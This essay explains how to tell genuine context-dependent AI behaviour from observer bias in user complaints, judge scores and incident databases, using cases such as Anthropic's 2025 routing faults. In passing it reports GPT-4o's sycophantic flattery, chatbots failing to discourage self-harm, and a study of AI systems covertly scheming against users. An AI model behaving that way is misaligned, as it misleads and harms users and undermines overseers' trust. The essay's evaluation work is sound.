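# Separating genuine context-dependence from observer bias when reports on an AI system disagree

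## Why reports on the same AI system disagree

Most knowledge of how an AI system behaves in use comes from reports, such as user complaints, raters' scores, auditors' findings, and labels from AI judges (language models that rate another system's output). Reports on the same system often disagree. The system may have behaved differently in different settings, people may have judged the same behaviour differently, or the evaluator may have received an unrepresentative sample of reports. The right response depends on which explanation applies. A fault that appears in one setting should be fixed there, but if a rater is too harsh, the rater should be recalibrated and the system left unchanged.

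In early August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's model family, began to complain that its answers had become worse, while others noticed no change. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first complaints were hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback, and the company's own evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When the complaints persisted, Anthropic investigated and found three separate infrastructure faults.

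One of them, a routing error, began on 5 August. It initially sent about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Exposure varied widely across platforms and users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude, the error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's Vertex AI it stayed under 0.0004%. The 30% counts people and the other figures count requests, so they are not directly comparable, but the hourly peak of 16% suggests that the difference was still large. Follow-up messages also tended to go to the same wrong server, which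 concentrated the bad answers among some users.

A Claude Code user who called the model degraded and a Bedrock customer who called it fine could therefore both be right about what they had seen. No one could have established this from their reports alone, because the two groups differed in who they were as well as in what they used, and programmers might have been more demanding customers. Anyone checking would also have needed to know where the requests had gone, information that Anthropic had but its users lacked.

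Reports disagreed in a different way about OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the launch, offline evaluations on prepared datasets generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small group of users received the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and no deployment evaluation tracked it. OpenAI followed the users' response, completed the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. It later described the launch as the wrong call.

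No routing fault caused this disagreement. The observers most likely applied different standards to much the same behaviour, since people tend to give a thumbs-up to a model that flatters them, and OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. But different standards may not explain all of the disagreement, because testers and users probably brought different conversations to the model. OpenAI lists among its lessons how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

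Child psychologists have faced the same puzzle since the 1950s, because parents, teachers and children give different accounts of the same child. Charamut, Racz and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health*, put the average correlation between such accounts at 0.28, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. *Whose School Is Safe?*, a study of 63 education systems, cites the classic finding by the psychologist Thomas Achenbach and co-workers that the correlation is 0.28 between different types of informant, such as a parent and a teacher, and 0.60 between informants of the same type. The higher figure is equally consistent with people in the same place seeing the same behaviour and with people in the same role sharing a bias. Researchers long treated all such disagreement as error. The Operations Triad Model, which Charamut and colleagues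 use, instead distinguishes disagreements that reflect real differences in behaviour between settings from those caused by measurement problems, including rater bias.

### The parts of a report

A *report* is one observer's recorded judgement of how an AI system behaved. The *observer* is whoever or whatever produces the report, and the *target* is the AI system. The *context* is the setting in which the target acted: the task, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools, the users, the software version, and any signs of a test, which the target may react to. A target's *disposition* is the part of its behaviour that holds across contexts and occasions. *Context-dependence* is a real difference in the target's behaviour between contexts, which would remain even if every observer were perfect. *Observer bias* is a systematic difference between an observer's reports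 and the behaviour observed, whether a general severity or a slant towards certain targets, contexts or traits. *Random error* is variation that follows no pattern and tends to cancel out over repeated runs.

If a report takes the form of a number, Y, these parts can go into one equation:

Y = μ + S + C + O + SC + SO + CO + e

μ is the mean over all targets, contexts and observers, and every other term is an amount by which one report departs from that mean. Each two-letter term is a single quantity, not a product, and stands for what a particular pairing adds beyond the separate effects of its two members. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) uses nearly the same equation for benchmarks that an AI judge scores, with test items in place of contexts, and traces it to work on educational testing by Cronbach and colleagues (1972) and Brennan (2001).

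S is the target effect, the equation's estimate of a model's disposition relative to the other targets. A model that hedges in every context, whoever is reading, has a low S on a scale of directness.

C is the context effect, which moves all targets together. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), five models chose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has the better "vibes", as part of different writing tasks. Every model leaned further towards countries of the Global South than its own average when it was writing a video-blog script, and further towards the Global North when the prompt named no writing task.

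O is an observer's general severity or leniency, and it can be large. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges rate 141 responses to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average score, and the wording of the judging prompt for less than 0.5%.

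SC is context-dependence specific to one target. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, some scenarios were disproportionately hard for one model but not for another. This interaction between model and scenario was statistically significant in all 22 combinations of domain and metric, and it accounted for a median of 11% of the score variance.

SO is an observer's slant towards a particular target, as when an AI judge gives extra marks to the house style of one developer's models. CO is a slant towards a context, so an auditor may be strict about medical answers and relaxed about small talk. Messing's data mix the two because each item is a prompt together with one system's response. Disagreement among judges over particular items made up another 16.7% of the variance. Messing argues that a judge with a large general offset needs recalibration or removal, while disagreement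 over items calls for a closer look at those cases.

The last term, e, is random error. One of Anthropic's three faults was so erratic that the same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next. In practice e also includes any three-way effect, such as one judge's odd reaction to one model on one item. Anand points out that a single run per combination cannot separate such an effect from noise. Repeated runs can, but only if the judge produces a new answer each time. In Anand's study, the software that relayed requests to the judges at first returned stored copies for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

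The relative sizes of S, C and SC depend on the trait. In a side experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write essays, news articles, Reddit posts and other texts, and scored them for emotion and personality with fixed classifiers. Averaged over eleven traits, differences between models (S) made up 40% of the variance in average scores, differences between contexts (C) another 40%, and the pairing of model and context (SC) 20%. These are shares of a small total, since the typical score differed from that of a reference text by only 0.3 percentage points. A fixed classifier is also a single observer, so if the style of a video-blog script skews its scores, the error counts as C. Trhlik and colleagues leave open how much of the pattern comes from the classifiers' calibration.

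The main experiment better shows how context compares with noise. On Llama-3.3-70B, changing the writing task shifted the choices significantly in 37% of tests. Rewording the prompt did so in 10%, and changing the sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, did so in 5%.

The meaning of C changes with the number of targets. With many targets, C holds what a context does to all of them and SC holds what it does to one in particular. With a single target there is nothing to compare it with, so S disappears into the mean, SC into C, and SO into O:

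Y = μ + C + O + CO + e

All of that target's context-dependence then appears as C. Anthropic's routing error would be part of C in a set of reports on Sonnet 4 alone, but would fall largely under SC if the set also covered other companies' models, because requests to those models never passed through Anthropic's servers.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a user gives a coding assistant 4 out of 10 in a terminal tool, and an auditor gives the same assistant 8 out of 10 through an API, the interface by which other programs call a model. Because both rated the same target, the four-point gap is the sum of the differences in C, O and CO, plus error. The gap alone doesn't show how much each contributed. Separating them requires two more reports, one from the user on the API and one from the auditor in the terminal. The figures below are invented and leave out random error.

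| Source of the gap | User, terminal (seen) | Auditor, API (seen) | User, API (predicted) | Auditor, terminal (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependence (C) | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| The user's general severity (O) | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| The user's slant against the terminal (CO) | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

If the difference is due to real context-dependence, the auditor will also give a 4 when using the terminal. If the user is severe in general, they will rate just as severely when using the API. A bias against the terminal alone would disappear when the user moves to the API, as would real context-dependence, so only another observer in the terminal can reveal it. If the gap comes from selective reporting, with the 4 typical only of users who bother to complain, it should disappear once the evaluator draws conversations at random and has observers rate them.

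These predictions assume that the observers don't all share the same bias, but sometimes they do. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. It included only models whose versions never changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models, from an average of 17.1%, and by 1.90 points a month for the same voter. People who arrived later were also harsher from their first recorded vote, so a change of observer did not remove the trend.

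An evaluator who treated each month as a context would have found a steady C and mistaken it for a decline in the models. Chen and colleagues could rule that out because they had held the target fixed. During 2024, the stronger model in each pair also won a constant share of the votes that picked a winner, which suggests that voters' standards had risen but their ability to tell better from worse had not changed. Controls for language, topic and difficulty left the trend at about 1.6 points, which suggests that harder prompts do not fully explain it. However, those controls rely on tags because the vote log contains no prompt text.

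*Whose School Is Safe?* also predicts that if disagreements reflect context, each observer's reports should be most accurate about outcomes in the context that observer sees. In the Anthropic case, complaints from Claude Code users should have tracked failures in Claude Code better than failures on Bedrock. If those users were merely harsher judges, this pattern would not appear. Testing this requires a measure of failure that does not depend on the complaints.

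### Why averaging or deferring to one observer fails

The two reports the evaluator has average 6 in every row of the table, whether the assistant fails in the terminal or the user is hard to please, so the average cannot help decide between these explanations. If the cause is context-dependence, the average also describes the assistant in neither setting. Charamut and colleagues describe an equivalent case in children. When a parent reports disruptive behaviour and the teacher does not, the child is likely to be disruptive with the parent but not with other adults, a difference that a combined score hides.

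Collecting more reports from the same observer does not help much either. Anand measures reliability as the share of the variance in average scores that reflects real differences between systems. With a single judge and an unlimited number of test items, it approaches

var(S) / (var(S) + var(SO))

and goes no higher, because the judge's slant towards particular systems is the same on the thousandth item as on the first. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, the limit was 0.798 for a panel of six current judge models, just short of the conventional threshold of 0.8. The limit depends on the method of scoring. When judges compared two answers side by side instead of giving each a mark, it rose to 0.986.

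The other common shortcut is to trust the most senior or best-informed observer. This would have worked at OpenAI in April 2025, when expert testers had noticed something that users missed, but not at Anthropic that August, when users were right about a problem that the company's evaluations did not detect.

In the spring of 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Techzine's *Debate over Claude's performance heats up among Developers* reports that Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD analysed thousands of sessions and concluded that the model was reasoning less deeply. The researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the benchmark results came from different test sets, and Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, pointed to product settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the complaints to three product changes: a lower default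 for reasoning effort, a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle, and an instruction to be brief. Each change affected different traffic on a different schedule, and none affected the API.

Anthropic did not at first reproduce the problems in internal use or in its evaluations. This was partly because some staff used a version of Claude Code for testing new features instead of the public one, so the best-informed observers were working in a different context from the people who were complaining. Anthropic found the effect of the brevity instruction only when it removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

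## Charting which observer saw which setting

To chart who used what, an evaluator can draw a grid with a row for each observer and a column for each context, then fill each cell with the number of reports that observer has made on that context. The evaluator can do this before looking at any scores, and the empty cells determine which questions the evaluator can answer from the scores. Such a chart would have exposed the mismatch at Anthropic in the spring of 2026, but only if it had separate columns for the public version of Claude Code and the version that some staff were testing.

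Columns should be narrow enough that nothing likely to change the target's behaviour varies within one. Rows need the same care, especially for AI judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), from the University of Stuttgart, compared ten models as judges of whether answers were correct. More detailed prompts lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Updating a judge can also change its scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI judges score the same 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them an average of 133 points lower, out of 1,000, than Sonnet 4.5 did. An evaluator who upgrades the judge between scoring the coding transcripts and the chat transcripts therefore has two observers, each of which saw only one context.

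### Why one context per observer is not enough

Suppose observer A reads coding transcripts from one AI system and flags 30 in every 100 as faulty, while observer B reads chat transcripts from the same system and flags 10. (All the figures for A and B are invented.) Subtracting B's report from A's removes the mean, μ, and leaves

Y(A, coding) − Y(B, chat) = [C(coding) − C(chat)] + [O(A) − O(B)] + [CO(A, coding) − CO(B, chat)] + error

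The left side of the equation, 20, is the sum of four terms: the context difference, the observer difference, the difference in the observers' slants towards the contexts they saw, and random error. More transcripts of the same kind shrink only the error. After a million of them, the evaluator would know very precisely that the other three terms add up to 20, but not how much each contributes.

If a set of values fits the data, adding any number k to C(coding) and subtracting k from O(A) gives another set that fits equally well. A's predicted report on coding stays the same because the two changes cancel, and B's report involves neither quantity. No statistical method can therefore choose between these sets from these data alone. The same holds for larger grids. *Subset connectedness*, a Winsteps help page for the rating-analysis program Facets, explains that a grid may fall into blocks that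 have no observer or context in common. All the estimates in one block can then move up or down together, relative to the other block, without changing the fit.

More elaborate statistics cannot solve this problem. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were known. On the 180 answers with usable verdicts, KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient, was 0.5223 for the judge and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, although the judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. In simulations at that error rate, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. A single judge with a single prompt gives a grid with only one row, which mixes the judge's errors with real differences among the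 answers and the checklist points.

### What a third and a fourth report add

Suppose A also rates the chat transcripts that B rated, and flags 24. That is 14 more than B flagged in the same transcripts and 6 fewer than A flagged in coding. The original gap of 20 is therefore made up of 14 from the difference between observers and 6 from the difference between contexts.

This split assumes *additivity*, meaning that the slant CO is zero and A is harsher than B by the same amount in every context. Three reports cannot test that assumption because they are just enough to determine an overall level, an observer gap and a context gap. B's rating of the coding transcripts would test it, since under additivity that rating should be 10 + 6 = 16.

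| | Coding | Chat | Context gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| B, if additivity holds | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| B, if additivity fails | 28 | 10 | 18 |

If B flags 28, the context gap is 6 according to A and 18 according to B, and the observer gap is 14 in chat but only 2 in coding, so there is no single way to divide the disagreement between context and observer. The evaluator could average each pair to get 12 for context and 8 for observers, but neither observer saw a context gap of 12. The four reports determine the size of the interaction, (30 − 24) − (28 − 10) = −12, but not its cause. A may be overlooking faults in code, or B may be overlooking faults in chat.

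An interaction of 12 could also be due to chance. If the cells are independent and each has 100 transcripts, its standard error is about 8. Detecting a real interaction of this size four times out of five would take about 370 transcripts per cell.

Whether additivity holds also depends on the scale. In flags per 100, a drop from 30 to 24 equals a drop from 16 to 10, but coding multiplies the odds of a flag by 1.36 for A and 1.71 for B. Many rating models use the logarithm of the odds, so they would show an interaction here that the counts do not. It is better to choose the scale before the fourth report comes in.

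For AI judges, an observer gap measured on one topic seems a fair guide to the gap on another topic under the same rubric, but a poor guide to the gap on a different kind of task. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian essays, which covered eight set topics, general severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in scores and severity towards particular topics for only 1.0%. Between these essays and a set of American ones, however, the judges' severity changed by −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. Even on the same Brazilian essays, asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones changed it by −0.79 to +0.41. Coding and chat probably differ more like two kinds of task than like two topics.

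### Kraemer's mix-and-match rule

In 2003, Kraemer and colleagues proposed a rule in child psychiatry for choosing observers when there are more contexts and more kinds of observer. The rule is part of what Charamut and colleagues call the Satellite Model. Informants should differ in context, such as home or school, and in *perspective*, the standpoint from which they report, such as self or other. Several informants with the same view of a child add little, just as a satellite navigation system cannot find a position from several satellites in the same place.

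For each pair of contexts, at least one perspective must cover both, and for each pair of perspectives, at least one context must contain both. With c contexts and p perspectives, filling every cell takes cp informants, but c + p − 1 well-chosen ones are enough, so a two-by-two grid needs three instead of four and a three-by-three grid needs five instead of nine. The simplest arrangement is a cross, in which one perspective covers all c contexts and one context contains all p perspectives. The two share a cell, which is why the total is one less than c + p. A's chat rating completed such a cross.

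A study can have enough informants and still fail if they occupy the wrong combinations of context and perspective. Kraemer and colleagues give the example of a mother, a father and a teacher, with home and non-home as the contexts and family and non-family as the perspectives. Both parents report as family at home, and the teacher reports as non-family outside it. Context and perspective always change together, so the design cannot separate their effects. Adding a clinician does not help, because the clinician is also non-family and outside the home. Perspective could instead be defined as male or female. If most of the teachers are women, mother and father then differ in perspective within one context, while mother and teacher share a perspective across two. Context and perspective no longer always change together, but this helps only if the informant's sex really affects the reports, which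 Kraemer and colleagues doubt in this case.

Once the informants are chosen, each one independently rates every child in a sample. Principal component analysis then converts the three scores for each child into three weighted sums that are uncorrelated across the sample. Suppose the informants are the child, who reports on both contexts, the mother and the teacher. In the ideal case the weights, up to scale, would be:

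| Component | Child (self, both contexts) | Mother (other, home) | Teacher (other, non-home) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perspective | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Context | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The trait component adds up what all three report. The perspective component compares the child with the two adults, and the context component compares the mother with the teacher. In practice, the analysis estimates the weights, and the researcher has to judge whether they resemble this pattern. *Optimal use of multi-informant data on co-occurrence of internalizing and externalizing problems* applied the approach to 2,230 Dutch adolescents, using reports from them, their parents and their teachers. It found components for perspective, context, overall severity, and whether internalizing or externalizing problems dominated.

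Naming a component "context" does not show that it measures context. Charamut and colleagues point out that earlier users of the model had assumed the components' names were accurate without testing them. They tested the names in a study of 134 adolescents, where the third informants were strangers who watched recordings of the adolescents meeting unfamiliar peers. The three components related differently to outside measures, which supports the names, though only in one fairly small sample.

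The method's main weakness is that it makes the components uncorrelated whether or not the real influences are. If the AI models that flatter users most also behave worst in long private conversations, user leniency and the effect of context will rise together across models, and the analysis will mix them. Three informants also yield only three components, so those three must include random error and any slant towards a context. Latent factor models can relax some of these restrictions but require other assumptions.

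The components also come from differences among the children, so the method needs many targets. An evaluator could try it with forty model versions, each rated by the same three kinds of observer. A single AI system has no such differences to analyse, but the rule for choosing cells still applies.

Reports on one AI system usually come from users who see the deployed product, laboratory evaluators who see internal tests, and an outside auditor who sees a sandbox, a separate copy set up for testing. Each observer is alone in one column, so the grid has three unconnected blocks.

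| | Deployed product | Internal tests | Auditor's sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | existing | | |
| Laboratory evaluators | to add | existing | to add |
| Outside auditor | to add | | existing |

If the laboratory and the auditor both rated a sample of deployed conversations, every observer would be linked to every other, but the rule would still not be met because no single observer would have seen both the internal tests and the sandbox. The rule is met once the laboratory also rates the auditor's sandbox transcripts. That makes six cells, one more than the minimum. The extra cell allows one test of additivity, because the laboratory and the auditor have then both rated the deployed product and the sandbox, which gives the same square of four reports as in the example of A and B. The users' own slant towards the product remains untested because they rate nothing else.

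To fill one of these cells, an observer should rate the same transcripts as the observer already there. If the auditor tries the product with new prompts, the conversations will differ from the users', and the two observers may have seen different contexts even though they appear to overlap.

### Linking observers in a sparse grid

Large grids are easier to check as networks, with a dot for every observer and every context and a line joining each observer to each context they have reported on. If every dot can be reached from every other along the lines, the grid is *connected*, and under additivity the data determine every difference between observers and between contexts. The smallest connected network has one fewer line than it has dots, the same count as Kraemer's c + p − 1. But Kraemer's rule is stricter, because two contexts in a connected network may be linked only through a long chain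 of observers, none of whom has seen both.

Labour economists face the same problem when they separate a worker's effect on pay from the employer's, and workers who change jobs supply the links. *Computing Person and Firm Effects Using Linked Longitudinal Employer-Employee Data* (Abowd, Creecy and Kramarz, 2002) gives an algorithm that finds which effects the data can identify. It works for any linear model with two such factors, including observers and contexts. Every line beyond the minimum closes a loop, and each loop tests additivity as B's coding report did. *Firm Wage Effects* (Kline, 2024) similarly uses graph theory to work out what the additive model implies for the pay of workers who switch employers, and checks how far real data agree. With enough extra lines, an evaluator could also use the method of *Branching Fixed Effects* (2025), which splits a network into statistically independent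 parts, each sufficient to estimate all the effects. The spread between the parts' estimates indicates how uncertain they are.

A network can be connected and still have too few links to give reliable estimates. *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (2016) shows that the accuracy of an estimate depends on how well its dot is connected to the rest. In a weakly connected dataset on teachers, the estimated effects varied substantially more than the true ones. Observers linked by only a handful of transcripts will likewise tend to look more different than they are. Links are often scarce in practice. Park, Kim and Zhu (2023), in *Discordance Minimization-based Imputation Algorithms for Missing Values in Rating Data*, combined ratings from several providers and found that 55.3% of the high schools in their data had a rating from only one, which means those schools can't be used to compare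 providers.

An evaluator who can assign the ratings can connect all the observers with a small share of the possible ratings. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 listeners each rated four of 198 musical samples. Each shared two samples with the previous listener and two with the next, and the last listener shared two with the first, forming a ring. This connected everyone with about 2% of the possible ratings, but comparing listeners on opposite sides of the ring means going through about 49 links of two samples each, and the error grows with every link. Linacre describes a minimal plan for essays in *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* that needs 8% of the full set of ratings and also has low precision. When most items can have only one rating, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023) recommend in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs* that all raters score one common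 linking set. This gave the smallest standard errors among the designs in which only some items had two or more ratings, though the errors were larger than when two raters scored every item.

For an AI system, this would mean drawing some transcripts from every context and having every observer rate them all. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used a similar set of 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations, to compare nine language models with human raters of hate speech. They held the comments' scores at their human values to place the models' severity on the human scale. In a separate comparison, they aligned the human and AI scales on a single survey question, about sentiment. The scales then agreed fairly well on the milder questions, but the models had a much higher threshold for saying a comment dehumanised people or called for violence. A linking set should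 therefore include serious faults as well as mild ones, since a correction based only on mild faults may not hold for serious ones.

AI judges make it affordable to fill the whole grid. Sunkavalli's study used 110,571 judge calls, which cost about $460 in total. If the same judges rate every context, each judge's overall severity cancels out when the evaluator compares contexts. *CyclicJudge* (2026) shows this cancellation for comparisons between a model's outputs. A judge's slant towards particular contexts does not cancel out, nor does a bias that all the judges share.

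Human raters may not follow the plan during data collection. Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, warns that raters who should change partners at each session sometimes stay together, which splits the data into separate blocks. Linacre advises starting the analysis with the first ratings, while there is still time to add a link between blocks. Before collecting any ratings, the evaluator can also fill the planned grid with made-up scores and use the software to check whether it is connected, as Winsteps suggests.

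### Drawing conclusions without overlap

If no one can add a link, comparisons within a block are still valid. A's flags on coding this month are comparable with last month's, provided A's standards have not shifted, as the standards of Chatbot Arena's voters did.

Comparing blocks requires an assumption. The whole gap of 20 is due to the observers if the evaluator assumes that coding and chat are equally prone to faults, and to context if the evaluator assumes that A and B are equally severe. Winsteps recommends trying both kinds of assumption to see what each implies. Random assignment can justify assuming equal severity for groups. If the evaluator had randomly assigned 200 raters to coding or chat, the two groups should be about equally severe on average. Users choose their own contexts, so random assignment can't justify that assumption for their reports.

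A weaker assumption is that the observers' severity and slants together account for at most b flags per 100 of the gap, in either direction. Before allowing for random error, the context gap then lies between 20 − b and 20 + b, so coding is the worse context as long as b is below 20.

The scores on Sunkavalli's American essays suggest how large b might be. The two trained human raters of each essay set differed in average severity by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range, while the harshest and most lenient AI judges differed by 15% to 33%. Essay marks do not convert exactly into flags per 100, but with an observed gap of 20, the context gap would lie between 19 and 21 if b were 1, and between −13 and 53 if b were 33. A gap of 20 between two trained people using one rubric is therefore probably due mostly to context, whereas the same gap between two different AI judges could be due entirely to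 the judges. There is no comparable figure for untrained users, so the evaluator has to consider whether a bias of 20 is plausible.

Outside evidence can replace the assumption. Anthropic's routing records, for example, showed how often each platform had sent requests to the wrong servers, without anyone rating a conversation. Correct labels for a random sample from each context can also replace it. If careful checking found faults in 25 of every 100 coding transcripts and 15 of every 100 chat transcripts, the context gap would be 10 per 100, and A would have flagged 5 too many and B 5 too few. Whoever produces the labels is then a third observer who has seen both contexts, and must apply the same standard to code and to chat.

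## Allowing for who reports and who stays silent

A chart of observers and contexts contains only the reports that people made, so it leaves out users who saw a fault but said nothing and users who never noticed it. Before comparing contexts by their complaints, an evaluator needs to know how likely users in each context were to notice and report a fault.

### The reporting equation

The number of reports to expect from a context is the product of four factors:

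expected reports = conversations × misbehaviour rate × chance of noticing × chance of reporting

The chance of noticing is the share of conversations with misbehaviour in which the user recognises the fault, and the chance of reporting is the share of those users who then tell someone. Only the misbehaviour rate describes the target, and the target's behaviour is context-dependent if that rate differs between contexts. The other factors can differ too. One product has more users than another. Users can easily tell when a program won't run, but they may not notice a made-up legal citation. Customers with a support desk probably complain more readily than people who have confided something private to a chatbot.

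The figures below are invented.

| | Private chat | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Misbehaviour rate | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of noticing | 40% | 80% |
| Chance of reporting, once noticed | 5% | 25% |
| Overall chance that a fault leads to a report | 2% | 20% |
| Expected reports | 200 | 2,000 |

The coding tool produces ten times as many reports even though the system behaves no differently there. Reports per conversation also differ tenfold, so neither adjusting for the number of conversations nor collecting more reports would reveal that behaviour is the same. Statisticians call such data *missing not at random* because whether a conversation has a rating depends on the quality the rating would have measured.

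The equation leaves out false reports. If one in every 1,000 conversations in which nothing went wrong also drew a complaint, each context would gain 990 reports, bringing the totals to 1,190 for chat and 2,990 for the other context. Five in six of the chat complaints would then be false.

### What each channel lets through

How often users give a thumbs-down depends partly on how easy the button is to find and understand. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, examined the feedback tools of 32 generative AI products and found that many were hard to discover or used unclear wording. They did not measure how many reports this prevents. Still, two products built on the same model could easily receive different numbers of votes because one hides the button in a menu.

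People are more likely to complain on social media about faults that make good posts. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, which seemed to affect everyone and produced answers that were funny or alarming to share. Reports of a fault that affects only a few users, in ways a screenshot can't show, may never spread.

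Researchers who search such posts add another filter. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for signs of AI systems covertly pursuing goals that their users or developers did not intend. They collected 3.4 million posts on X that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a chat, and used words suggesting either scheming or a reaction such as shock. After language models screened the posts and duplicates were removed, 698 incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 remained. The search would have missed a post that calmly described the same behaviour without an image or a link to a chat.

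Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that a company which invests more in detecting violations finds more of them, so the figures it publishes can rise while harm per message falls. Whistleblowing channels receive what insiders know and are willing to risk their careers to report, so they are a good source on concealed problems but a poor guide to how often ordinary faults occur.

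### How an incident reaches a public database

Public incident databases draw mainly on the news. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database (AIID), while the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gathers news reports automatically. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six stages that an incident must pass through before it enters a database.

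| Stage | What has to happen | What tends to drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can see the harm | Slow, subtle or diffuse harm |
| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure as the cause | Harm from systems that people don't know are involved |
| Recording | Someone makes a record and it survives | Harm in sectors without regulators or formal records |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Cases that a company prefers to keep quiet, or whose victims lack money or influence |
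| Capture | The database picks up the report | Undramatic stories and those not in English |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Patterns of harm with no single event |

Losses multiply across the six stages. If half of the incidents that reach each stage pass it, 1.6% reach the database, and if 80% pass, 26% do. A moderate difference at every stage therefore produces a 17-fold difference in the final count.

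AI incidents involving children are poorly detected and disclosed. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 such incidents, notes that growing dependence on an AI system rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. Every case in its data came through a third party, such as a journalist or a regulator, and none includes the child's own account. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2%.

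Mengesha and colleagues found that, at the capture stage, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions, and that most contributors came across incidents passively, by reading the news. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 AIID incidents and 4,743 related reports, and state that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. The most active submitters are, or have been, its editors. News articles also seldom contain enough technical detail to explain a failure, and only 5.8% of new incidents since the AIID began tracking responses include a response from a developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues therefore use the database to study how society responds to AI failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that such databases hold only what someone has published or volunteered.

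An incident database can contain a tiny fraction of the cases that occur. Mengesha and colleagues tried to count the conversations in 2024 in which a US user sought support and a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents. From OpenAI's published figures and data on usage, they estimated that there were 2.4 million. This estimate is probably too high, because it applies results from a set of especially challenging conversations to all conversations on the subject, and OpenAI's figures to other companies. But even if it were a thousand times too high, the database would contain fewer than one case in a thousand.

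Also, not every entry represents a separate event. For 2025, the OECD monitor returned 77 matches on the same question. Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, which left three individual cases.

Trends are more reliable than totals if the share of incidents lost at each stage stays constant, because that share cancels when one period's count is divided by another's. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found 65 incidents in their first month and 319 in their last, a 4.9-fold rise, while posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold. More talk about scheming therefore does not fully explain the increase. But neither figure measures how much people used AI agents, so the rate of misbehaviour per use may have risen much less than 4.9-fold.

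Trout and colleagues tried to adjust for usage. Between 2023 and 2025, their incident index rose 3.8-fold and their usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. They take this as a sign that AI has become more reliable, although they call the incident index's validity weak. They also suspect that AIID incidents are increasingly under-reported as AI becomes routine. A falling chance of reporting would lower the ratio just as a falling misbehaviour rate would, so the ratio alone is not enough to distinguish them.

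### Audit samples and weights

An evaluator with access to the logs can have observers rate randomly chosen conversations, so that the selection doesn't depend on what users notice or report. With 2,000 conversations from each context and a true misbehaviour rate of 1%, the 95% interval would run from about 0.6% to 1.4%, narrow enough to rule out a tenfold difference. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1% and 2% would require about 2,300 conversations per context.

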